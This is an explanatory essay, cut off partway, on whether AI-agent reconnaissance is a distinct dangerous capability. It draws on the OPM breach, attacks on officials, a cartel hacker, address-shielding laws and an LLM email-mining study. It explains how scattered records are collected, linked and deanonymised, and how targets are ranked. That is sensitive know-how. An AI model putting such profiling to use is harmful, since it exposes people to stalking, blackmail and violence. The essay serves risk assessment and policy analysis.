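# Automated reconnaissance by AI agents as a dangerous capability

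## What reconnaissance is and why its cost has protected people

Reconnaissance is the gathering and combining of information about a target before acting against it. Armies, burglars, fraudsters, stalkers, spies and the police all do it. They usually want a target profile, which is a structured record of a person or organisation that helps someone act against them. A good profile of a person covers who they are, where they are, what they have access to and how someone could put pressure on them. Making one has usually taken a trained person hours, sometimes weeks. Large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text, can now do much of this work. People who study AI risk disagree about whether that is a danger in its own right or a small part of dangers they already watch for.

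### Machines and people, public records and stolen ones

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, defines reconnaissance as any gathering of information that can support targeting. This includes two kinds of work. Technical reconnaissance maps a target's computers, accounts and software weaknesses, for example by finding which machines answer a scan or which version of a program a server runs. Reconnaissance on people and organisations covers employees' names and roles, the data each employee can access, and the firm's suppliers and working hours.

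Scanning touches the victim's network, so a defender has some chance of noticing it. Reading a staff page and a few social media accounts touches nothing that the victim's security team controls, and MITRE says in *Gather Victim Identity Information* that preventive controls cannot easily stop this. According to the same entry, the hacking group Star Blizzard studied its victims' interests and their social and professional contacts to work out how to approach them, and Scattered Spider, a criminal group, took employees' names from earlier data breaches. Language models matter most for this kind of reconnaissance because so much of the raw material is prose.

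The information used in reconnaissance also differs in how people obtain it. Open-source intelligence comes from information that anyone can lawfully see or buy. Breach data are records that someone stole from an organisation and then kept, sold or published. The distinction matters in law, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much damage a record can do. A report by outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, excludes stolen data from its definition of commercially available information. Even so, the lawful market it describes is full of facts that an agency could once have learned, if at all, only through targeted surveillance of a person (ODNI, 2022). The sellers are data brokers, companies that collect a few details from each of many sources and combine them into a profile of a person. The report cites a Duke University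 study of ten large brokers, three of which advertised that they could supply data to identify US military personnel.

Removing the names gives limited protection. The advisers recall that the New York Times obtained more than 50 billion location records from the phones of 12 million people. Its reporters used some public information to start identifying those people within minutes. They could track President Trump through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail.

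### From scattered records to a profile

Intelligence services call the early part of this work find and fix. The US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), defines finding as identifying a person of interest and mapping the network around them, and fixing as settling on a specific place and time to reach them. Analysts do this by studying where the person sleeps, which routes they take, and whom they visit and trust. Finding alone can take days or weeks, partly because no single source is enough. An intercepted signal may give a location without a name, an aircraft's camera may track someone without showing who they are, and an informant may know a person's intentions but not their location.

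The same logic works on a civilian, with duller sources. Take an invented woman, Ruth Tarrow. Five facts about her sit in five places:

- A trade conference's programme lists Ruth Tarrow as a control-systems engineer at a regional water company.
- A running club posts its results, and R. Tarrow appears in the Tuesday evening race nearly every week.
- A greyhound charity's newsletter thanks Ruth T. for adopting a dog called Pilot.
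- On a pet owners' forum, a user called "slowlane" grumbles that surgery on a greyhound called Pilot has put them two months behind on the mortgage.
- A stolen customer list from a pet-food shop holds R. Tarrow's delivery address.

She would probably shrug at any one of these. The forum post is the most private, and it has no name on it.

Someone building a profile first collects pages, posts and files that might concern the water company's staff, most of them useless. Then they extract facts from the prose and tables as short statements, such as "owns a greyhound called Pilot". Next they link records that belong to the same person. Slowlane and Ruth T. own the same greyhound, so the profiler can connect the slowlane account to Ruth. Specialists call linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person deanonymisation. From the joined record the profiler can infer things nobody wrote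 down, for instance that Ruth needs money and that her house is probably empty on Tuesday evenings. Finally they rank the people they have profiled. If they also profile the company's other 400 employees, Ruth comes out near the top, because she has access to the plant's controls and is in debt. The Army has a formal ranking scheme, CARVER, which scores a target from one to five on criticality, accessibility, vulnerability and three other criteria, but a blackmailer can use a cruder method.

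The profile depends on linking each fact to the right person, and mistakes in linking do the most harm. If there are two greyhounds called Pilot, the profile may attribute a stranger's debts to Ruth, and whoever holds it may act on it anyway. But it takes surprisingly few facts to single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic results. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender together could identify 87% of the US population. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

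### Practical obscurity

All five facts about Ruth could be found before language models existed, but the tedium of finding them protected her. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, the protection people have because facts about them, though available, take too much work to collect and connect.

The phrase became part of American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A television correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for one man's criminal record, arguing that he had almost no privacy left to lose because arrests and convictions are public events. The justices disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between what a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations around the country might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. They reasoned partly that if the government had to spend money to compile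 and index these files, their contents could not have been freely available beforehand. They also held that a compilation has a power over privacy that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". But the ruling interprets a law on the release of government records, and does not stop a private person who is willing to do the searching.

Bankston and Soltani, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, based an account of privacy expectations on what it costs to watch someone. Gizmodo cited two of their figures, up to $275 for a covert car pursuit and as little as $0.04 an hour for tracking a suspect's phone. They were responding to a Supreme Court case about a GPS device that followed a suspect's movements for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted in The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance*, thought that only an unusually important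 investigation could have justified the expense of old-fashioned tailing. That expense limited who was followed, without any need for legislation. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) extends the argument to spying, where analysts' time has been too expensive to spend on most people.

Suppose a profile costs *c* to build and raises an attack's chance of success by *p*, and that success is worth *v* to the attacker. Building the profile pays when *pv* > *c*. To take invented numbers, if an investigator's time costs $2,000 and the profile adds five percentage points, it is worth building only for victims worth more than $40,000. If the profile costs $2, the threshold falls to $40, which almost anyone with a bank account exceeds. This calculation fits fraudsters better than stalkers. A stalker has one victim in mind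 and is willing to spend months on them, but he may lack the skill.

### What an AI agent changes

Computers have matched names across databases for decades, but the older methods needed facts already arranged in columns. In the best-known case, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings from a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset to public ratings on the film site IMDb. A language model can also read ordinary prose, such as a charity newsletter or a forum post complaining about a vet's bill, and write down what each implies about a person in a form that allows comparison.

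An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as web search, and some freedom to choose its next step. It can pick out the dog's name as unusual enough to look up, then drop the lead if nothing comes of it. Human investigators have always worked this way, whereas a fixed script follows the same steps for every target. Someone who runs one agent can run a thousand, one for each employee of the water company, paying only for the computing.

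Lermen and colleagues stress that their models exploit the same clues a skilled investigator would spot, but at a lower cost. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a broader claim in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argues that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He was defending his company's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and he gave no measurements.

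### Uplift, and who gets it

Measuring this means estimating uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the best means available without it. Those means include search engines, data brokers and hired investigators, so a model that produces an impressive profile may still add little.

Uplift can mean speed (the same profile, sooner), scale (more profiles for the same labour) or depth (facts this attacker would never have found or connected). *Forewarned is Forearmed*, a survey of AI-assisted hacking by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), makes a similar distinction between capability uplift, where software takes over tasks that used to need an expert, and throughput uplift, where many attacks run in parallel. A novice gains mostly depth, since he could not otherwise have done the work at all. A well-staffed state already has people who can do it, so it gains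 scale and can finally read the files it has been storing.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, forecast how much each type of attacker would gain from AI over two years, on a four-step scale from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". For reconnaissance, it put novices on the third step and states and organised criminals on the second. These ratings are analysts' judgements, and they combine research on people with the search for vulnerable devices. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it almost certain that attackers were already using AI to improve existing methods of researching victims and processing stolen data. It still expected novices to gain from a low base, but thought that in the near term only highly capable states could get the full benefit of AI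 in advanced operations. The two assessments are compatible. A small improvement for an intelligence service might do as much damage as a big one for a clumsy stalker, because the service applies it to millions of records.

### Whether it is a danger of its own

There is a reasonable case that reconnaissance doesn't deserve separate treatment. NCSC's glossary defines it as the first stage of a cyberattack, and MITRE describes it as an aid to later phases. On that view, Ruth's profile hurts her only once someone sends the fraudulent email, breaks into the house or makes the threat, so it makes sense to test whether models help with those acts instead. It is also unclear what a separate test would measure. People pay for language models because they read, search, compare and rank, so a limit on those skills might catch every capable model. A recruiter drawing up a shortlist does much the same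 as Ruth's profiler, with better intentions. Lermen and colleagues are alarmed by their own results, but they acknowledge that their method breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking tasks that each look benign, and they doubt that AI companies can detect and block it.

This argument doesn't cover the cases where no later phase follows. Risky Business, a security publication, describes how a small Catholic outlet used commercially available data to expose an American priest as a user of the dating app Grindr. Compiling the data and publishing the result did the harm, without any hacking. However, the outlet didn't need a language model to do this, which supports the sceptics.

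Four questions separate the two sides.

1. **Does the ability cause serious harm without another tracked capability?** AI developers test their models for a few kinds of harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattack, and commit to extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. If every serious harm from profiling also required, say, skill at breaking into computers, safeguards on that skill would cover most of the problem.
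2. **Would existing tests miss it?** A model could be hopeless at attacking software and very good at working out who slowlane is.
3. **How much does the model add to what attackers could already do?** The answer will differ between a jealous former partner and a foreign intelligence service, and it changes whenever brokers or search engines improve.
4. **How severe and widespread is the harm?** A single murder is severe, and ten million slightly more convincing scam emails are widespread. Safeguards meant for catastrophes may suit neither.

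## The stolen US personnel files: what a state could do before language models

How much a language model adds depends on what its user could already do, and a large intelligence service could already do a great deal. For example, in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed the theft of some of its files. OPM held the background checks on people applying for federal jobs and security clearances.

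### What the hackers took

Hackers took ordinary personnel records on 4.2 million people in one breach and background-investigation files in a related one. OPM's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) says the investigation files contained the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and the rest were mostly applicants' spouses or live-in partners. Since 3.6 million people were affected by both breaches, the total was 22.1 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The hackers also took fingerprints, initially thought to be those of 1.1 million people. OPM (2015) raised that figure in September of that year after finding archived records it had not analysed.

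A background investigation collects much more than the name, password and perhaps card number found in most breach data. The government is trying to find out who might betray it, so it asks roughly what a foreign recruiter would ask. Route Fifty's *OPM* (2015) reported that the files covered health, criminal and financial history, past addresses, relatives and acquaintances, and that some included notes from investigators' interviews. According to the Press Herald, they also held details of friends and relatives who had acted as references. Some covered a person's sexual history, or whether a foreign government could put pressure on family members abroad.

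So a single file was close to a finished target profile. The thief also didn't have to work out which facts belonged to which person, because the applicant had written everything on one form under one Social Security number.

### What is known about their use

The official findings are mostly about the theft. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, named the hacking group Axiom as the likely culprit in a breach discovered in March 2014, and another group, Deep Panda, in those discovered in April 2015. The attribution relied on the malware and on similarities to earlier hacks, according to Federal News Network. The report said little about the consequences except that the damage to the intelligence agencies "will never be truly known", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM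 Hack*.

US officials have publicly accused China of mass data theft. In 2020 the government accused the Chinese military of the 2017 hack of the credit-monitoring firm Equifax, as Fortune (2020) reported. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, told the magazine Foreign Policy on the record that Chinese hackers had collected health, financial and travel data on much of the American population, and that China uses bulk personal data to track dissidents and other perceived enemies. The article does not quote him as saying that China had used the OPM files to unmask spies.

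That claim comes from anonymous sources. According to three former officials in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, Chinese intelligence began around 2013 to identify undercover CIA officers soon after they landed in African and European countries, in some cases as soon as they had cleared passport control. The CIA had no direct proof of how this was done, but its officials inferred that Chinese analysts had combined stolen health and travel data with US personnel records. In a 2015 Los Angeles Times passage reproduced in Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*, two US officials similarly said that such cross-checking had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who helped undercover agents abroad.

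Former CIA officials told Foreign Policy that by about 2010 China's intelligence services had built databases of flights and passenger lists. Other former officials said that Chinese spies had also hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. Someone who holds both the travel data and the personnel files can look up each American official who arrives and check whether the career on file fits the job that person claims to have. A small irregularity may be enough to expose an undercover officer. US officials concluded that Russia had identified some CIA staff at the Moscow embassy from differences between their pay and that of real diplomats, and they suspected that China had passed on the OPM data that made this possible.

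This account is plausible, and the technique would have been within China's reach, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it is true. The exposures began around 2013, before either of the discovery dates in the House report, so the account requires an earlier theft from OPM. The support for that is one former official's recollection that US intelligence knew of a first OPM hack in 2012, and Foreign Policy itself notes that nobody has established when the compromise happened. China also had other ways to learn who CIA officers were. Between 2010 and roughly 2012, it exploited a flaw in the CIA's covert messaging system and destroyed the agency's network of agents in China, and some of the people it caught could presumably have described their handlers. The two news reports may also share sources.

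### Which parts still needed people

A passenger list and a personnel table share fields such as name and date of birth, so ordinary database software could join them. Machine analysis of messier public data also worked before ChatGPT. A Silicon Valley contractor used it to study Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the US government, with far better results than human analysts had achieved alone, according to Fortune (2024). Language models add little to matching tables, so AI accounts for only part of what a state can now do with stolen records.

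The investigators' interview notes were harder to use because they were written in English prose, so a Chinese service needed readers who knew the language well and whom it trusted with secrets. A former senior official of the National Security Agency told Foreign Policy that around this time Chinese intelligence moved from only stealing large datasets to also sifting them quickly. The official also said that US analysts saw Chinese intelligence facilities being built near language and data-processing centres. That would make sense if the service lacked translators and processing capacity.

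If a trained reader needed half an hour for each of the 19.7 million applicants' files, reading them all would take one person almost 5,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Even a rich state would instead use the tables to pick out a few thousand interesting people and read only their files. It would miss anyone whose weakness showed up only in the interview notes. If a language model could read a file for ten cents, again an invented figure, reading all of them would cost about $2 million.

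People also had to judge motive. Two officials may each owe $60,000 and have financial records that look identical. One resents his employer and is afraid his wife will find out about the debt, while the other has told his wife and his security officer and would report a stranger's offer of help the same afternoon. A recruiter has to guess which is which, and a wrong guess may expose the whole operation.

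### Heuer and the horse races

Reading everything might not have made those guesses better. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 on how people reach judgements from incomplete evidence. In the chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* he argues that analysts often go wrong because they misinterpret the information they have, and that agencies might do more good by spending some of their collection money on improving analysis.

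He relies on an experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973). Slovic recruited eight expert handicappers, who forecast horse races from statistics, and showed them 88 variables from a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the 5 variables he would most want to have, then the best 10, 20 and 40. The handicappers then received real data from 40 past races, with the horses disguised, and ranked the five horses most likely to win. They ranked the horses in each race with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 variables, and stated their confidence each time.

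With five variables, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time. Guessing would have given 10%, since each race had ten horses. They expected to be right 19% of the time, so they judged their own skill well. Collins gives the rest of the figures in *Additional information*. Accuracy was still 17% with ten variables and with 40, but confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%. Individually, two of the men improved, three got worse and three stayed about the same. Slovic also found that when they judged races a second time, they contradicted their earlier rankings more often if they had more data.

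Eight people is a small sample, and the study's design favours the result in two ways. The handicappers started with the five variables they considered most useful, so they had already judged the later ones less useful. They also always saw the short list first, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the same race for the fourth time.

But other experiments point the same way. In one described in Heuer's chapter, which is closer to profiling, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file on a man's life in four parts and asked them 25 questions about his personality after each. Their confidence rose strongly as they read on, but their accuracy hardly changed. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. In a betting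 experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, although they believed the names helped.

Heuer acknowledges that more information sometimes helps. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports three studies in which people who gathered more information made better estimates, provided the information was relevant. This is consistent with Heuer's view that judgements improve when analysts get more accurate information about a factor that matters, or a better understanding of which factors matter. He thought that further detail on points they had already considered, or facts that make no difference, mainly made them more confident. In a spy hunt, a flight record showing that a supposed trade attaché keeps visiting a city with no trade would help, but more detail about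 his divorce probably wouldn't.

Heuer also separated analysis that depends mainly on data from analysis that depends mainly on the analyst's ideas. Assessing whether an army division is ready to fight depends mainly on data, since there are agreed rules for doing it, while explaining an unexpected political event depends mainly on the analyst's ideas. Working out who someone is and where they are is closer to the first kind, but working out whether they would betray their country is closer to the second, and there more files may only add detail to a wrong judgment.

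The Supreme Court and Amodei both express the fear that harmless scraps of information add up to a revealing whole. Heuer thought a version of this idea, the mosaic theory of intelligence, was misleading. In his experience, the same piece often fits several pictures, and analysts tend to form a picture first and then choose the pieces that suit it. His objection is strong when analysts are trying to work out someone's motives, but weak when they are trying to establish someone's identity, because a date of birth either matches or it doesn't.

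### Language models as analysts

Language models ease the limit on how much text can be read, and they can also draft a first report from it, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). Since governments keep what they steal, this could help them use old files as well as new ones. Addresses and passwords go out of date, but knowing about someone's relative abroad or hidden illness may still be useful ten years later.

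Intelligence agencies have started to use models for their own analysis. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had recently produced its first AI-generated intelligence report (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person was involved in writing it. Neither article indicates whether the report was good.

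There is little research on how well models do this work. Many earlier tests used multiple-choice or recall questions, and *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) argues that these miss the skills analysts need, such as connecting evidence to a particular attacker. *Before the Action* (2026) came closer to the job by giving 15 models 988 cases and asking for plausible hypotheses, either directly or with a set of 12 techniques adapted from analysts' training. One was the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst sets out rival explanations and checks the evidence against each. The paper describes the techniques' effect as conditional, which suggests that good procedure alone won't fix a model's judgement.

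*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that, among 14 leading models, those most likely to reach the right conclusion from neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed by slanted ones. This is more troubling for anyone who relies on AI profiles. If a spy-catcher already suspects an official and asks a model to explain the suspicious pattern in her file, the model may well supply an explanation. It would be selecting evidence to fit a conclusion, as Heuer's analyst does, but faster and with more evidence to choose from.

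Reading everyone's file also produces many false identifications. Suppose that 2,000 of 20 million people are undercover officers, and that a model spots 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,800 undercover officers and 200,000 other people, so less than 1% of its identifications would be correct (its precision). Now suppose the service first uses travel records to narrow the search to 500 American officials who landed in one capital, 25 of them undercover. The same model would find 22 or 23 of the undercover officers and wrongly flag about five other officials. The old structured data therefore remains valuable even to a service whose model reads files very well.

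A service that follows the wrong diplomat wastes a few days, but some errors have more serious consequences. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. The report was wrong, and officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the analyst misidentified the cargo, so the fault may not lie mainly with the software.

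## Physical attacks on people located through records and surveillance data

An attacker who already knows whom he wants to hurt needs far less information than an intelligence service does, and an address may be enough. Official records of three violent cases show what the attackers knew and, in part, how they learned it. Two happened before ChatGPT came out, and in the third the FBI found notebooks full of names. The cases are therefore evidence of what attackers could already do without a language model.

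### The attack on Judge Salas's home

On 19 July 2020 a man posing as a delivery driver opened fire at the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, killing her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounding her husband. In *Statement of Judge Roslynn Mauskopf* (2021), Mauskopf, who ran the federal courts' administrative office and was urging Congress to pass a privacy law, described the attacker as a disgruntled litigant who had found Salas's home address and other personal information on the internet. Salas said that the man also knew which church the family attended and had a "complete dossier", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge targeted in shooting by misogynistic lawyer calls for more protection* (2020). She pointed to companies that sell personal details.

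He had apparently prepared for other victims too. JURIST's *US federal judge targeted by gunman calls for better protection* (2020) mentions reports of dossiers on more than a dozen people. The FBI also linked him to the killing of a lawyer in California eight days earlier. In an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews, Salas said agents had found a pistol, ammunition and a folder on the Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor in his locker.

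Roy Den Hollander, the lawyer accused of the attack, died soon afterwards of an apparently self-inflicted gunshot, so there was no trial at which prosecutors had to prove where each fact in the dossiers came from. Mauskopf does not say how much time or money the dossiers took to compile. One man with an internet connection could find the address, but the attack also required a gun, a disguise and the will to kill.

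### The Minnesota shootings

In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter shot and badly wounded John Hoffman, a Minnesota state senator, and his wife at their home. He later shot and killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of Minnesota's House of Representatives, and her husband Mark at their home.

Police found notebooks in the car of Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman's alleged killer that named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's address next to her name. Police also found a list of 11 data brokers, with notes on which were free and what information each needed for a search, according to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025). The brokers were people-search sites, which let the public look up individuals. 404 Media reported that some of these sites make it very easy for essentially anyone to find another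 person's address.

Experts told The Record that investigators had never before recovered such strong evidence tying a data broker to the murder of a public official. The list shows that Boelter had looked into these sites, but it doesn't establish that any of them supplied Hortman's address. He had also written that most American property records are public. One of the experts, Jeff Jockisch, said that data brokers "get people killed every day" without the police noticing. He may be right that detectives seldom check, but his firm sells digital protection to executives, and the article gives no count of such deaths.

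Finding addresses was a small part of Boelter's preparation. He admitted spending months identifying and stalking his targets (Schmidt and Lauer, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reports that he also made surveillance trips and took notes on the homes. According to the Justice Department, he equipped himself with firearms and body armour and disguised himself as a police officer (*After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers*, 2025). At the Hortmans' door he claimed to be making a welfare check and gave a false name and badge number.

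Boelter went to four homes that night. One was empty because the legislator who lived there, Kristin Bahner, had taken her family on holiday. In the Army's terms, he had found her but not fixed her, because after months of preparation he still didn't know where she would be that night.

Boelter pleaded guilty in June 2026 to all six federal counts, which covered stalking, murder and the shooting of the Hoffmans (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*). In July a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years. He also faces state charges of murder and attempted murder, and that trial is scheduled to start on 10 May 2027 (MPR News, *Vance Boelter's state murder trial delayed until next year*, 2026).

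### The cartel's hacker in Mexico City

Salas and Hortman held public office, so their attackers knew their names from the start. A drug cartel looking for informants has a harder task because informants do all they can to stay unknown. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) briefly describes how one cartel allegedly found informants.

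In 2018, during the FBI's work on the case of Joaquín Guzmán, the drug lord known as El Chapo, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker who offered services for exploiting phones and other devices. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a record of calls made and received. The FBI told auditors that the hacker also used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. According to the case agent, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and in some instances to kill them.

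This account rests on one person with cartel connections and on what the FBI told auditors, who were reviewing its defences rather than investigating murders. An appendix to the audit uses the looser wording "intimidate and/or kill", so the deaths are less certain than headlines suggested. Lyngaas, in *Mexican drug cartel used hacker to track FBI official*, notes that the inspector general did not identify the hacker. The audit's account of the episode also mentions no prosecution, so the claims against the hacker and the cartel remain allegations. It doesn't state what the hacker was paid or how long the work took. The job required access to phone data and a city's cameras, and someone had to work out who all those people were. Few criminals could do that themselves, but this cartel could apparently hire someone who did.

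The auditors also describe a cruder attempt by the head of an organised crime family, who suspected that an employee was an FBI informant. He searched the employee's call logs for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. Anyone with access to the phone could do this in an afternoon, but doing it for everyone in a large organisation would take a staff. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General warned that recent commercial technology has made it easier than ever for less sophisticated countries and criminal groups to exploit such data. Some officials at the FBI and CIA called the threat "existential".

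### Whether reconnaissance was the bottleneck

Cheaper reconnaissance should produce more attacks, or worse ones, if reconnaissance is what holds attackers back. That is doubtful for a lone attacker pursuing one prominent person. In 2013 a gunman bought a Florida judge's address online for $1.95, according to Mauskopf, and fired a shot into the house that missed the judge's ear by less than two inches. At that price, an AI model can save an attacker little money. Mauskopf also lists murders of federal judges in 1979, 1988 and 1989, before the public web existed.

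Suppose that a man like Boelter spends 300 hours preparing, including 10 looking up addresses (both figures are invented). Software that found the addresses instantly would shorten his preparation by about 3%. He would still have to watch the houses, get the equipment and drive from door to door. Boelter had more than 45 names and reached four homes, and even perfect profiles of everyone on the list would not have let him visit more than one home at a time. Better information might still have made the attacks worse by sparing him the trip to an empty house.

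These cases are limited evidence, though, because they all involve people who found their victims. A man who wants to hurt someone but gives up after an hour of searching will probably never appear in an FBI affidavit, so nobody can count the attacks prevented by the difficulty of finding people. Finding a victim is also much harder when the victim is hiding. A violent husband whose wife has moved to escape him may lack only her new address, so cheap help with the search could matter more to him than to anyone pursuing a well-known politician.

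The Mexican case is better evidence for the bottleneck claim. If 250 of the 300 hours had been spent identifying the attaché's contacts, automating that work would leave 50 hours, and the same team could run six such operations in the time one used to take. The same applies to operations that watch hundreds of people at once, as some of those uncovered in 2026 did. A language model would look up each unfamiliar number and name and read whatever had been written about the person. It still wouldn't give anyone access to a phone company's records or a city's cameras, and ordinary software can match times and locations.

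These cases give sceptics a good argument against treating reconnaissance as a separate danger. Safeguards on hacking and biological weapons would not have stopped the two American attackers, who needed no help with either, but a model would probably have added little to what they could already do for a few dollars. In Mexico City a model might have added a lot, but the reconnaissance there depended on hacking, which developers already watch for. The case for a separate category needs examples where a model adds a great deal and the attacker doesn't have to hack into anything.

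### Laws that shield officials' addresses

Lawmakers have focused on keeping home addresses private. After the attack on the Salas family, New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, named after Judge Salas's son. The law allows judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families to ask businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

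In December 2022, Congress passed a federal counterpart for federal judges and their families, the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act. As Mauskopf summarised the bill a year earlier, it would bar data brokers from knowingly selling these people's personal details and give other businesses 72 hours to take the details offline after a written request. It would make an exception for news and matters of public concern. Judges and relatives could sue a broker that knowingly and wilfully violated it and recover at least $10,000.

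The federal Act does not cover state legislators like Hortman. When she died, neither federal law nor most states' laws let elected officials force data brokers to remove their information, according to The Record. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz proposed giving lawmakers that power in 2023, but their bill failed. Klobuchar's name was reportedly in Boelter's notebooks.

Data brokers have fought these laws in court, mainly on free-speech grounds, with mixed results. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that sues on behalf of people covered by New Jersey's law, has filed hundreds of cases, according to the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco. A federal trial court upheld the law, and the defendants appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Before deciding, the appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what mental state the law requires (New Jersey Courts, *Atlas Data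 Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, 2025). In August 2026, the state's justices replied that a company can owe actual damages without proof of fault, and they left the law's constitutionality to the Third Circuit, the New Jersey Globe reported.

On 27 October 2026 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down West Virginia's version, holding that it unlawfully restricts speech based on its content and makes data brokers liable in too many circumstances. Smalley (2026) notes in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure* that officials there could sue a business without first notifying it. The judges called the statute notably different from similar ones in more than a dozen other states, so those may survive.

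Connecticut has gone further by letting ordinary consumers delete online profiles that contain their personal information. Several people-search companies have sued to block the law, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*. They argue that it singles out businesses for publishing material that is already public.

### Whether removing records helps

Removal can restore some practical obscurity, because an impulsive attacker who can't get an address in two minutes may cool down before he finds another way. But Boelter's list had 11 data brokers. If each had a 90% chance of properly removing an address, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would still have it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. Even if all 11 removed it, any public property record would remain.

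The effect on violence is hard to measure because attacks are so rare. Mauskopf names seven judges who were killed or shot at, or whose families were attacked, between 1979 and 2020, which is roughly one every six years. Even if a law halved that rate, it could take decades to be confident of the difference. Threats are more common, but they are a poor measure of how easily people can find judges' addresses, because anyone can send a threat to a courthouse without knowing where the judge lives. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, recorded 926 threats and inappropriate communications in 2015 and 4,261 in 2020.

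The laws also cover only the kinds of information they list. Mauskopf's summary of the federal bill lists many kinds, including car registrations and the names of children's schools, but not the family's church, which Salas said her attacker knew. A language model could find a detail like that in a parish newsletter, so removing addresses from databases may protect people less as attackers begin to use such models.

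## Reading stolen files for leverage: the Enron experiment and the campaigns of 2025

A thief who copies everything on a computer usually ends up with more than he can read. The hackers who took OPM's files got them already sorted by person, and a state can pay people to read them. A gang that infects ten thousand home computers gets ten thousand unsorted collections of emails, photos and scanned bills, and has nobody to go through them. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the reading. Their main material was a public collection of half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

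The scenario starts after the attacker has taken control of the victim's machine. Going through the files is still reconnaissance, because the attacker has not yet made a demand and needs to find out what the victim would pay to keep secret.

### Deep attacks and wide ones

Carlini and colleagues divide attackers into those who put great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and those who put almost none into each of millions of people. Hardly anyone can put great effort into each of millions of targets, because that effort has required human labour, which is also why practical obscurity has protected people.

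The paper puts this into a simple formula, adapted from earlier research on ransomware:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

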